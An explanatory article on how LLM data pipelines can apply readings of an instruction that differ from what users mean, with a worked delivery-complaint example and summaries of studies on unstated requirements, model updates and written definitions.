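# Mismatches Between What Users Mean and What Models Apply in LLM Data Pipelines

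## LLM data pipelines and what counts as a mismatch

A large language model (LLM) data pipeline is a program that sends a collection of texts to a language model, usually one at a time, and gathers the answers in a table. The user writes the request once, in ordinary language, and the program repeats it for every text. A retailer can use a pipeline to find complaints among its customer messages, and a law firm can use one to extract termination dates from its contracts. These jobs used to require hand-written keyword rules, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or people to read every text.

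A *record* is one item that the pipeline processes. The *instruction* is the text that specifies what the model should do with every record, and the *batch output* is the full table of results. A short instruction leaves many details unspecified. The model may fill in those details differently from what the user intended, across thousands of records, and return answers that each look correct. A *mismatch* is a systematic difference of this kind between what the user meant and what the model did.

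Database companies now sell such pipelines as a standard feature. Snowflake's *AI_FILTER for filtering with natural language predicates (General availability)* (2026) describes a function that lets business users filter a table by a plain-language condition, such as "customers who were frustrated with delivery delays". Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* lists functions that filter, score, classify and aggregate, with a preview mode for millions or billions of rows. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate how much rule-breaking content its users see. US government staff have used similar prompts to sort humanities grants and veterans' contracts.

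### Map, filter and reduce

Programmers build these pipelines from a small set of operations whose names are older than language models. An operation that a language model carries out from a written instruction is called a *semantic operator*. The paper *Semantic Operators* (2024) formally defined the term and presented LOTUS, an open-source system that runs such operators.

A *map* goes through the records one at a time and adds something new to each. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of journalists with a large collection of police files, many hundreds of pages long. The model is instructed to find any instances of officer misconduct, and for each file it returns a list of officers' names with a short description of what each one did. A *filter* applies a yes-or-no question to each record and keeps those that get a yes. A *reduce* turns many records into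 one result, such as a single summary for each officer across all the files that name him. *Sema* (2026) describes the simplest version, which puts every value into one prompt. Large groups may not fit, so DocETL feeds in the records in batches and updates a running draft, while LOTUS summarises small groups and then summarises the summaries.

Users often chain these operations. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025), which presents an editor for building pipelines, describes a chain for student course reviews. A map extracts the complaints in each review with supporting quotations. Another step merges complaints that differ only in wording, such as "professor talks too fast" and "professor speaks quickly", and a reduce then writes a report on each theme. The paper points out that the model may not extract the kind of complaint the user cares about. The wrong themes then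 enter at the first step, and a user who reads only the final reports may not notice, because the reports are fluent and backed by real quotations.

### The filter as a formula

The filter is the easiest operator to write down exactly. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation*, define it as

σ_M(e)(T) = { t ∈ T | M(t, e) = True }

where T is the table, t is one record in it, e is the instruction and M is the model. The program combines t and e into a prompt, sends the prompt to M, and keeps t if M answers "true". For 10,000 records the basic method makes 10,000 separate calls, and, as *From Interpretation to Compilation* (2026) puts it, the model interprets the condition at runtime for each item.

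The database language defines what an ordinary filter such as "amount > 100" means, so anyone can work out whether a row belongs in the result without running the query. The instruction e has no such definition. It appears in the formula only as an input to M, so its meaning in practice is whatever M does with it, and nothing in the formula represents what the user meant. A different model may select different records for the same instruction, and both results will satisfy the formula. Oracle's *AI Filter Function* explicitly ties the result to the model's response. The function returns TRUE only when the model responds with a "yes" and FALSE otherwise, so a reply asking what the user meant would also count as FALSE.

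Some systems guarantee accuracy only relative to a model's own answers, so a filter can meet a 99% accuracy target while applying a rule that its user would immediately reject. LOTUS defines correct behaviour through a "gold algorithm", which for a filter means running a chosen model on every record. It then looks for cheaper methods and guarantees, with a probability the user can set, that their results stay within a target accuracy of the gold algorithm's results. Hou and colleagues save calls by grouping similar records, querying the model on a sample from each group and labelling the rest by a vote of the sampled answers. Their guarantee bounds how far the results can differ from the answers the model would have given. *PROBE* (2026), which proposes another fast filter, explicitly does not assume that the model's labels are ground truth.

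### Intended and applied readings

The *intended reading* is the rule the user would endorse for deciding each record. The definition says "would" because few users have the whole rule in mind when they start. A shop manager who asks for complaints about delivery may never have thought about a parcel that arrived on time at a neighbour's house, and will decide whether it counts only when she sees such a case. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers who test AI products, uses the term *criteria drift* for when looking at outputs changes a user's standards. Researchers who need a fixed rule write a *codebook*, a set of category definitions and boundary rules. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) includes a codebook for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial"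 scores 0, while a plan to prepare for Friday's tutorial by reading all five assigned articles scores 2.

The *applied reading* is the rule that best describes what the model did across the records. An observer has to infer it from the outputs, since the model may not have followed a rule it could state. Some pipelines ask the model for a *rationale*, a short reason for its output on each record. Unlike the applied reading, a rationale covers only one record.

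A mismatch is easier to check for when a model writes a database query than when it acts as a semantic filter, because the query shows the criterion applied and the filter does not. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (Mahmud and Kandogan, 2026) describes a test in which an agent based on GPT-4o turned 236 analytical requests into database queries. In 153 cases (65%), the query ran without error but did not match the meaning of the request. For "severe collisions", the agent selected those with at least ten people injured, a threshold that anyone who opens the query can see. For a "sustained negative balance", it selected any balance below zero. The 65% does not predict the rate for other systems, because the researchers wrote the requests and judged the queries themselves, gave the agent no domain-specific guidance, and used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late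 2026.

Many mismatches arise because an instruction is ambiguous or underspecified. An instruction is *ambiguous* when its wording supports two or more distinct readings. In a scenario from the DocWrangler paper, an analyst asks for each patient's "discomfort level" in transcripts of medical visits. She wants to know how ill at ease the patient seemed when talking to the doctor, but the model reports physical symptoms. An instruction is *underspecified* when it leaves out a requirement the user has. "Flag complaints about delivery" contains no word with a double meaning, but it doesn't specify whether a complaint still counts once the shop has resolved it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which ambiguity is a property of the language and underspecification arises between a request and its context.

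Neither property produces a mismatch every time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models can often guess requirements the prompt leaves out, though inconsistently. A filter still has to settle on a reading of any open term, because it gives each record a yes or a no. The title of *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) refers to this settling, which the paper treats as a concern only when it leads to a specific harm. For a user with one definite meaning in mind, the harm is that the model applies a different one.

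### Errors of other kinds

A wrong output does not by itself show a mismatch, because the error may be random. Fang and colleagues separate random annotation error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which departs from the intended concept in a consistent direction. If the model misses a complaint about a late parcel on one run and catches it on the next, the error is random. But if it flags every complaint about delivery fees when the user did not want them included, the error is systematic and counts as a mismatch.

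The distinction matters to anyone who uses the labels in later calculations. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug study in which the true effect was 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of about 0.62. A second set of labels was more accurate overall but systematically undercounted adverse events in the treatment group, and it gave an estimate of 0.37.

A hallucination is output that the record does not support. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) examined the errors of the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 1,975 sentences from radiology reports. When labelling how a disease had progressed, the model sometimes inferred a change that the report did not mention, and the study classed these errors as hallucinations. It treated the category as not applicable to a yes-or-no labelling task. (It also traced some disagreements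 to mistakes in the human labels, a possibility to rule out before blaming any model.) A filter that flags a complaint about fees has likewise invented nothing, since the customer's own words contain the complaint.

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) extends the term "hallucination" further with "intent hallucination", which covers answers that omit or misinterpret part of the request even when every fact in them is true. In one example, GPT-4o is asked for Spanish explorers who had circumnavigated the globe and names Magellan, who was born in Portugal. This is close to a mismatch, but the paper's measure scores each response separately, so it doesn't cover the pattern across records that defines a mismatch.

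The model may also lack the ability to do the job. Shankar and colleagues note that a police file of several hundred pages may be too long for the model to take in, and that even when it fits, the output may omit instances of misconduct. A practical test is to state the rule in full and run the pipeline again, which should reduce errors caused by a mismatch but not those caused by a lack of ability. The test is rough because a model can depart from a definition in its prompt. The guide from hamel.dev similarly separates preferences that teams "never actually specified" from failures that persist after they have fixed the prompt.

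### Three gaps between user, pipeline and data

The DocWrangler paper, which also reports a study with ten users, sorts the difficulties into three gaps, or "gulfs", adapting an older scheme by the design researcher Donald Norman. The gap of comprehension lies between users and their data, because there is too much text to read and too many outputs to track. The gap of specification lies between users and the pipeline, because users have to discover what they want and then express it as operations and instructions. The gap of generalization lies between the pipeline and the data. It remains even when the instruction captures the user's intent perfectly, because the model may still fail on long or complicated records. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described a single gap for language models in general, which consists of not knowing what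 the task should be, how to instruct the model, and what to expect back. The DocWrangler paper treats that gap as covering all three of its own.

Mismatches belong mainly to the gap of specification. The manager who writes "delivery" but means "late or missing parcels" has left part of her rule out of the instruction. The gap of comprehension makes this more likely, since she would have excluded complaints about fees if she had known how many there were. If a model has her full rule and still overlooks a missing parcel mentioned at the bottom of a long email thread, the error belongs to the gap of generalization.

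### A worked example: complaints about delivery

Suppose the manager has 10,000 customer messages, and 800 of them complain about a late or missing parcel. She runs a filter with the instruction "flag complaints about delivery". The model flags 1,200 messages, including 760 of the 800 she wants. The other 440 are also complaints about delivery in the ordinary sense, but they are about delivery fees, a rude driver or a box left in the rain.

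| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing parcel | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Any other message | 440 | 8,760 | 9,200 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged messages that she wanted, is 760 / 1,200, or 63%. Recall, the share of wanted messages that the model flagged, is 760 / 800, or 95%. Overall agreement, the share of all messages on which the model and the intended reading give the same answer, is (760 + 8,760) / 10,000, or 95.2%. Overall agreement is high mostly because of messages that have nothing to do with delivery, and a filter that flagged nothing would still agree with the intended reading on 92% of messages.

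The number that reaches the manager's report is 1,200, which is 50% too high. Dobi and colleagues give the general relation. If θ is the true share of positive records, r the recall and f the false positive rate (the share of unwanted records that the model flags), then

measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Here θ is 8%, r is 95%, and f is 440 / 9,200, or about 4.8%. The first term gives 7.6% and the second 4.4%, which add up to the model's figure of 12%. The false positive rate is small, but it applies to 92% of the messages. As the target gets rarer, a larger share of the measured positives are false. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true share of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all measured positives false. They add that the false positives at Pinterest are rarely harmless content and are typically close to the policy line, much as a complaint about fees is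 close to one about lateness.

Solving the same relation for θ recovers the true 8% from the measured 12%. The manager needs r and f to do this, and she can get them only if someone who knows the intended reading labels a sample by hand. The correction fixes the total but leaves the 440 unwanted messages in the table.

Even a correct total would not show that the filter labeled individual items correctly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the open model Zephyr labeled tweets for hate speech, and its overall rate exactly matched the true rate of 43.0%, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones.

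An inflated total doesn't prove a mismatch either, because 440 random false alarms would also have produced 1,200. A mismatch and random errors have different effects when the manager compares one month with another. If the shop raises its delivery fee in March, complaints about the fee will increase the flagged count that month even though parcels arrive as promptly as before, and she may look for a fault in the warehouse. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns more generally that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias a later analysis by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study.

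## How models fill in what an instruction leaves unsaid

The shop manager's instruction, "flag complaints about delivery", leaves open whether a complaint about a delivery fee counts. A new employee could ask her, but the model returns only "yes" or "no" for each of her 10,000 messages. The results table has no column showing that the model chose whether to count complaints about fees, rude drivers or wet boxes.

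### From an incomplete instruction to a label

The model usually receives only the instruction and the text of one message, such as "£6 to deliver one pair of socks is a joke". It has no information about the manager's reason for asking, the report she plans to write or the other 9,999 messages.

The model then calculates a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on how the model was trained, first on a huge collection of human writing and then on examples and feedback that teach it to respond to requests. Many people would count a complaint about the price of delivery as a complaint about delivery, so "yes" may get a fairly high probability for the message about socks.

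A simplified formula shows what happens to the manager's own reading. Call the reading that includes fees "broad", and the reading that covers only late or missing parcels "narrow". Then

P(yes) = P(broad) × P(yes | broad) + P(narrow) × P(yes | narrow)

where P(yes | broad) is the probability of a "yes" under the broad reading. If the model in effect gives the broad reading a weight of 0.7 and the narrow one 0.3, the message about socks gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A real model need not represent the two readings separately, so the weights are only a way to picture its uncertainty.

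The program must record a single answer. If it takes the most probable token, it records "yes" for this message and every other message with similar probabilities, and the table doesn't show the 0.3 probability of "no". Some programs instead draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three in ten such messages get a "no". An observer could mistake these for random errors, although they come from a question that the instruction didn't settle.

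The model processes each message in a separate call, so its treatment of fees can vary from one message to the next depending on the wording.

Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may well mention that "delivery" could include fees, but it usually doesn't reach the table. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, calls this text a hidden chain of thought, and OpenAI shows it to developers only in summary, if at all. Even if developers could see all of it, a filter that keeps only the final "yes" would discard it.

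### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. When the intent is unclear, they should make a safe guess if they can, state their assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. They should also assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and avoid trivial questions. This favours the most common meaning of a term, which suits most users but not someone with a specialised or unusual definition in mind.

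OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only in interactive settings. When a program will read the output, the model should return exactly what the request asks for, in the exact format, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. The model can recognise this setting from a required output structure or a phrase such as "just the code, with no formatting". A filter that must return "true" or "false" fits this description closely.

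OpenAI (2024) gave developers a setting called "interactive". When it was on, the model's default style included clarifying questions, and when it was off, the model was to avoid chatty behaviour and return only the requested content. By October 2025 the setting had disappeared, and models had to infer the situation from the request.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a further revision of the document, dated 29 October 2026, that puts faithfulness to human intent first among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it includes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. This guidance may make little difference to a typical filter call, which contains no earlier conversation or memories. Mowshowitz (2026), in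 *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". That judgement covers the document as a whole, so teams that depend on the rule about programmatic output should check its current wording.

Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, relies less on specific rules. They generally prefer to cultivate good judgment in the model, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and want the model to care about people's deeper intentions. Such a model would try to work out why the manager wants the complaints, though one message and a four-word instruction give it little evidence. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that relying on judgment makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. These drawbacks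 matter more in a pipeline than in a chat, because the manager needs the model to treat message 9,000 as it treated message 9.

Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. The documents are evidence of what the developers intend, but only tests can show what a given model does with a given instruction.

### Why a label leaves no room for a question

The examples in the October 2025 Model Spec show that a model has less room to state its assumptions when the output format is stricter. When a user in a chat asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user can ask about a different Rochester. The user gets an immediate answer and can see what the model assumed.

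In another example, a developer asks a model to translate some Python code into JavaScript and wants only the code back. The right behaviour depends on where the code will run, but OpenAI counts asking about this as a violation. The approved answer includes a code comment noting that it is for Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript. The format allows comments, so the output can include this assumption.

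In a third example, a developer asks the model to add type annotations to a function and to output only the modified code. The function has a likely bug: it returns zero whenever all the numbers in the list are positive. OpenAI wants the model to add the annotations and leave the bug in place without mentioning it. If a user makes the same request in an interactive chat, the model should point out the bug.

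A yes-or-no filter restricts the model even more, because the output has no place for a comment. OpenAI asks models to give the best answer that fits the requested format, even when a better answer doesn't fit, so "Yes, if fees count" becomes "yes". If the model broke the format to ask a question, a system like Oracle's would record the question as FALSE.

Whoever builds the pipeline can give the model a way to raise questions. One Model Spec example gives the model a function called "ask_clarifying_question", which it uses to find out whether a user wants code that runs faster or uses less memory. A filter could similarly offer a third label, "unclear", or a second column for assumptions. This helps only if the model recognizes when something is unclear, and *What Prompts Don't Say* cites several studies in which models often failed to detect ambiguity in users' requests. An "unclear" label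 also doesn't distinguish a garbled customer message, which affects one record, from an instruction that doesn't cover fees, which affects hundreds. The manager could settle the question about fees with one answer before the run starts, but the model encounters it one message at a time.

### How often models meet unstated requirements

A model that cannot ask what the user meant may still guess correctly. *What Prompts Don't Say* measured how often models do so in three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice, and describing a product for an online shop. The researchers took 200 inputs for each task from existing datasets and used half of them for the final tests.

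The researchers collected 60 requirements, 20 per task, by using GPT-4o to extract requirements from prompts published by companies and individuals, brainstorm ways a response could fail, and examine the mistakes of three smaller models. After removing near-duplicates and overly specific items, they asked three people which requirements were important and kept those that at least one person chose. Examples include a reminder about visas in travel advice and a minimum length of 500 characters for product descriptions. A developer might not want all 20 requirements for a task, but could plausibly want any one of them and forget to write it down.

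Each test prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers checked every output against all 20, using short programs for some checks and a language model for others. People who reviewed a sample of the language model's verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them. Each requirement appeared in some prompts but not others, so the researchers could measure the effect of stating it.

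They ran the prompts on GPT-4o, the open model Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model o3-mini. Leaving out a requirement reduced the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by up to 93.1% for individual requirements. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the model met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. Each case is one requirement under one combination of model and prompt, so the figure does not mean that 41.1% of outputs were satisfactory.

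| Type of requirement | Cases in which the model reliably met it without being told |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
| Conditional, such as a weather warning when one is relevant | 22.9% |
| Taken from published prompts | 65.2% |

The low figure for conditional requirements is the most relevant to data pipelines because the boundary rules in a codebook are often conditional, such as "do not flag the complaint if the shop has already resolved it". A labelling instruction that omits such rules may therefore work less well than the overall figure suggests, although the study did not test labelling.

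The figures also suggest that people tend to write down requirements models already meet and leave out conditional ones. Models met most of the requirements from published prompts by default, and only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the full list. The evidence from published prompts is thin, as it covers about 21 requirements from a handful of prompts.

Models' performance also varied more than twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones when the researchers compared prompts that stated different sets of requirements. A user who adds a sentence about one detail may therefore change how the model treats another that the instruction never mentions.

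The reasoning model did best, reliably meeting 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may well guess more of what most users want. Greater ability helps less when two rules are both sensible and users differ on which they prefer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about values, arguing that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make. The manager's choice about resolved complaints depends on what she wants to measure, which even a better model cannot infer from the customer's message.

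### What happens when the model changes

A model's guess about an unstated requirement may suit the user today but change when the model is updated. *What Prompts Don't Say* compared results across three versions of GPT-4o and across three versions of Llama 3 70B. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. When a requirement was unstated, 5.9% of the results fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim unless the prompt asked for this.

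This is probably because developers train new versions to follow instructions more closely, which preserves the behaviour a prompt specifies. Default behaviour, which the prompt doesn't specify, may still shift as a side effect of other changes.

Such updates can reach a pipeline without a change in the model's name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 28 May 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant was updated in both ChatGPT and the API to improve response style and quality. The notes do not mention labelling, and the update may not have affected it. But if a model's default treatment of delivery fees did change between April and June, the manager's monthly count would change too, even with the same instruction and the same kinds of messages. *What Prompts Don't Say* recommends testing every known requirement after each update, including those that the prompt deliberately omits. For a filter, this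 means keeping a small set of borderline messages with the correct answers and rerunning the filter on them after each update.

### Why stating everything can also lower accuracy

Writing every requirement into the instruction only partly helps, because models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o, or about three missed requirements per output, and to 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

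Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while obeying other formatting rules. Compliance with others fell sharply without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples when explaining code fell by 81.3%. The researchers attribute such drops to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

They therefore looked for ways to choose what to state. One method treats each requirement as a switch that is either on (stated) or off (left to the model's default). With n requirements, a prompt corresponds to a list r of n ones and zeros, and the aim is to find

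r* = argmax f(r), with r ∈ {0,1}ⁿ

where f(r) is the average rate at which outputs meet all the requirements, including those that are switched off. With 19 requirements there are 2¹⁹ combinations, or more than 500,000, so the method tries a few and uses the results to pick the next ones. On Llama 3.3 it raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41 to 45%. A second method, which gave an existing prompt-improvement tool separate feedback on each requirement, raised accuracy by 5.8%. Two standard tools without such feedback gave inconsistent results.

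Both successful methods start from a list of requirements and a way to check each one. They cannot supply a rule the user has not thought of, and users often discover such rules only by reading outputs.

It is uncertain how far the drop from 98.7% applies to labelling. A travel answer has to satisfy many requirements at once, whereas a delivery complaint may involve only one or two of 19 boundary rules. The model still has to find the rule that applies, and it may override a definition even when the instruction states it. The result gives a manager little reason to leave out three or four important exclusions, but a stronger reason not to paste a 40-page codebook into the prompt without testing the effect.

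### The case for sensible defaults

These findings give some support to letting models fill gaps. If a model already does what the user wants, an instruction to do it lengthens the prompt and may distract the model from instructions it does need. *What Prompts Don't Say* suggests deliberately leaving some requirements out, as long as someone keeps checking that the model meets them.

OpenAI describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. It defends them on the grounds that they let people predict what a model will do without writing a full set of instructions each time, and users can override them. Few people could work without defaults, since even a short request leaves open more details than its writer could list, and most of them do not matter. If a manager had to answer a question about every one, it would be less work to read the messages herself.

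The argument is strongest when the user can see the default and correct it. Someone who asks a chatbot about colleges in Rochester finds out at once which Rochester it assumed. With a filter, the user sees a count of 1,200 and has little reason to wonder about fees. OpenAI itself says that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and more widely deployed.

### Ambiguity collapse

A model's default interpretation is harder to defend when a term has no ordinary meaning to fall back on. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* opens with the case of an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" in 2023 and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing every book by hand. The paper warns that when terms such as "hate speech" or "qualified" have several legitimate interpretations, a model picks one and so bypasses the people who would normally argue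 over it.

Unlike the manager, a school board may have no agreed meaning for the model to match. Its members would reach one by discussing particular books, but a finished list of titles takes away their reason to have that discussion.

The paper groups the possible harms by whether they affect how people deliberate, the results they act on, or the shared meaning of words over time. Several apply to batch labelling. A forced label makes borderline cases look as settled as clear ones. The model's standards can also replace the user's while the result appears neutral. The paper cites work showing that different models apply incompatible definitions of "hate speech" when moderating content. If others reuse the labels, for example as the correct answers in a test dataset, the first model's interpretation can become the standard for later models.

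Researchers who sort interview passages into themes often put passages that don't fit easily into a temporary "miscellaneous" group, return to them later, and sometimes revise their themes as a result. If a model gives every passage a theme on the first pass, the researchers have no such group to return to.

Human institutions also force unclear cases into categories, and a person filling in a yes-or-no column loses the borderline cases just as a model does. The paper answers that a model applies its choice on a far larger scale, that people tend to accept its output as final, and that courts and similar bodies have named decision-makers who give reasons and hear appeals. The last point is the most persuasive, though it depends on how an organisation uses the model. A school board that published its definition and let parents challenge individual decisions would keep much of what the paper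 defends. The paper also illustrates the harms only with examples, and does not measure how often they occur or how they compare with those of the human process that a model replaces.

The paper accepts defaults where most people share a meaning and a mistake is easy to reverse, because there they save effort at little risk. But the school district's main decision was how broadly to read "sex acts", and a batch run over the catalogue could settle that before anyone had discussed it.

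## When a model's own concept overrides the written definition

The shop manager can try to end the guesswork by writing down her rule: "Flag a message only if it complains that a parcel is late or missing. Complaints about fees, drivers or damaged boxes do not count." The model may still flag some complaints about fees, because her definition is only one of the things that affect its answer.

Even with a written definition, the usual meaning of a delivery complaint, which the model learned in training, still affects its labels. Where the two meanings agree, they support the same label, and nobody can tell which one produced it. They conflict only where the user's rule departs from common usage. For the manager, those cases are the complaints about fees, which are why she wrote a definition.

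Political scientists often face this problem because projects define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, compare two definitions of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events in the news, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. If a model applied the everyday idea of a protest under both codebooks, the two datasets would look alike when they should differ.

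### Comparing the model's concept with the user's

The most detailed study of this conflict is by Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and eight open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families on toxic language. The five main datasets contain tweets labelled for hate speech, social media posts labelled for offensive language (OLID), chat from online games (GameTox), comments on Fox News stories, and forum comments (Jigsaw). Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset.

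Each dataset has its own definition of the category being labeled. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), the researchers' plain-language summary, gives the example of "you are awful at this". The remark might count as toxic in a game, where it insults another player, but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

To measure how close a model's own concept is to a dataset's definition, the researchers asked each model to describe in its own words what content qualifies as, say, toxic. They then used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, on both the model's description and the dataset's definition. The similarity of the two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers averaged the result over six encoders and called it *definition-specific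 familiarity* (DSF):

DSF = (1/6) × [cos(E₁(a), E₁(d)) + … + cos(E₆(a), E₆(d))]

where a is the model's description, d is the dataset's definition, and E₁ to E₆ are the encoders. The measure needs only a definition and a few prompts, so a user can calculate it before labelling anything.

A sixth dataset brought the total to 54 model and dataset pairs. Across these pairs, the correlation between familiarity and accuracy was +0.74, but much of that reflects differences between datasets. Some are easier than others, and Jigsaw's definition is a single sentence, which may lower its similarity to any longer description. The researchers therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes each dataset's average to measure whether models with higher familiarity are also more accurate on the same dataset. It was +0.41 (95% confidence interval +0.15 to +0.62).

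Familiarity accounts for roughly a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41² ≈ 0.17). To check whether models did well because they had memorised the texts, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a text and compared its continuation with the real one. Three measures of memorisation had slightly negative partial correlations with accuracy, from −0.15 to −0.19.

The finding supports choosing a model whose description of the concept is close to the user's definition, but it does not prove that a closer concept causes better labels. A more capable model might both write a better description and label more accurately, and removing each dataset's average does not remove differences in general ability between the nine models. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that a causal claim would require changing familiarity while holding other factors fixed.

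### How often a better prompt corrects an error

If a model starts with the wrong concept, the obvious remedy is to explain the right one. Casanova and colleagues first ran each model with only the name of the task, a condition known as *zero-shot*. They then ran it again with more information, such as a definition or four labelled examples, and calculated the *rescue rate*:

Rescue rate = P(correct with the fuller prompt | wrong in zero-shot)

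The fuller prompt corrected 34.8% of the original errors overall. The share ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, so larger models were not always easier to correct.

The models also stated their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Fuller prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors that models made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. The researchers call this tendency of confident errors to persist *decision stickiness*.

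The 34.8% figure probably covers more than prompts with a correct definition. A note to one of the supplementary results indicates that it also includes prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets, which can't be expected to correct errors reliably. Average accuracy gives a cleaner comparison. It rose from 80.3% with the task name alone to 82.0% with the dataset's own definition, so a correct definition did help, but by less than two percentage points.

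Repeated correction did not work well either. The researchers took a sample of zero-shot errors from six of the models. They showed each model its earlier answers and added labelled examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors overall and 8.5% of the high-confidence errors. Seeing their earlier answers may have encouraged the models to repeat them. A filter processes each record without earlier answers in the prompt, so the single-prompt results better reflect how a pipeline behaves.

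Examples helped more on tasks that didn't involve toxic language. In a smaller test on detecting irony and telling subjective sentences from objective ones, four examples raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 78.8%, while a definition alone raised it to 68.5%. The examples corrected 45.0% of the zero-shot errors.

### What happens when the definition is wrong

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from other datasets. Some counted only attacks on people's identity, such as their race or religion, while others included rudeness or sarcasm. If the models had ignored the definitions, these changes would have made little difference to the labels.

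| Definition in the prompt | Scope | Accuracy | Excess of positive labels, in points | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | Varies | 82.0% | Reference | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech | Narrow | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Twitter hate speech | Narrow | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| GameTox toxicity | Medium | 79.6% | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| OLID offensive language | Medium | 81.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% |
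| General toxicity | Broad | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | Broad | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The models labeled too few texts as toxic when given narrow definitions and too many when given broad ones. Because the labels moved in the direction each definition called for, this is strong evidence against the idea that a model's own concept simply overrides the written definition.

Stated confidence stayed between about 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, and it was highest for one of the wrong definitions. The score estimates how likely a text is to fit the definition in the prompt. It doesn't measure whether the user meant to supply a different definition, so the manager cannot find a misreading by looking for labels with low confidence.

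The Fox News definition also has a higher average than the datasets' own definitions, 82.6% to 82.0%, but the two averages cover different texts. The researchers didn't test borrowed definitions on the datasets they came from, so the Fox News average leaves out the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest texts in the study. On the four datasets where the researchers used the Fox News definition, six of the models averaged 81.8% with it and 81.5% with no definition.

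Some borrowed definitions did clearly raise accuracy on individual datasets. The same six models scored 70.5% on the Jigsaw comments with no definition and 77.4% with OLID's definition of offensive language. On the Fox News comments, the Twitter definition of hate speech raised accuracy from 72.3% to 78.4%, while the gaming definition lowered it to 61.6%. The Twitter definition was written for a different dataset, but both datasets label hostility towards people because of their identity. The gap between the best and worst borrowed definitions was almost 17 points on Fox News, compared with 5 to 9 points on the other four datasets.

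A definition can also change many labels while leaving accuracy almost the same, so accuracy alone can hide its effect. With the Twitter definition, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its earlier errors but got 21.0% of its earlier correct answers wrong. The model's zero-shot accuracy was 78%, so in 1,000 texts with about 220 errors and 780 correct answers, the definition would fix about 162 labels and break about 164.

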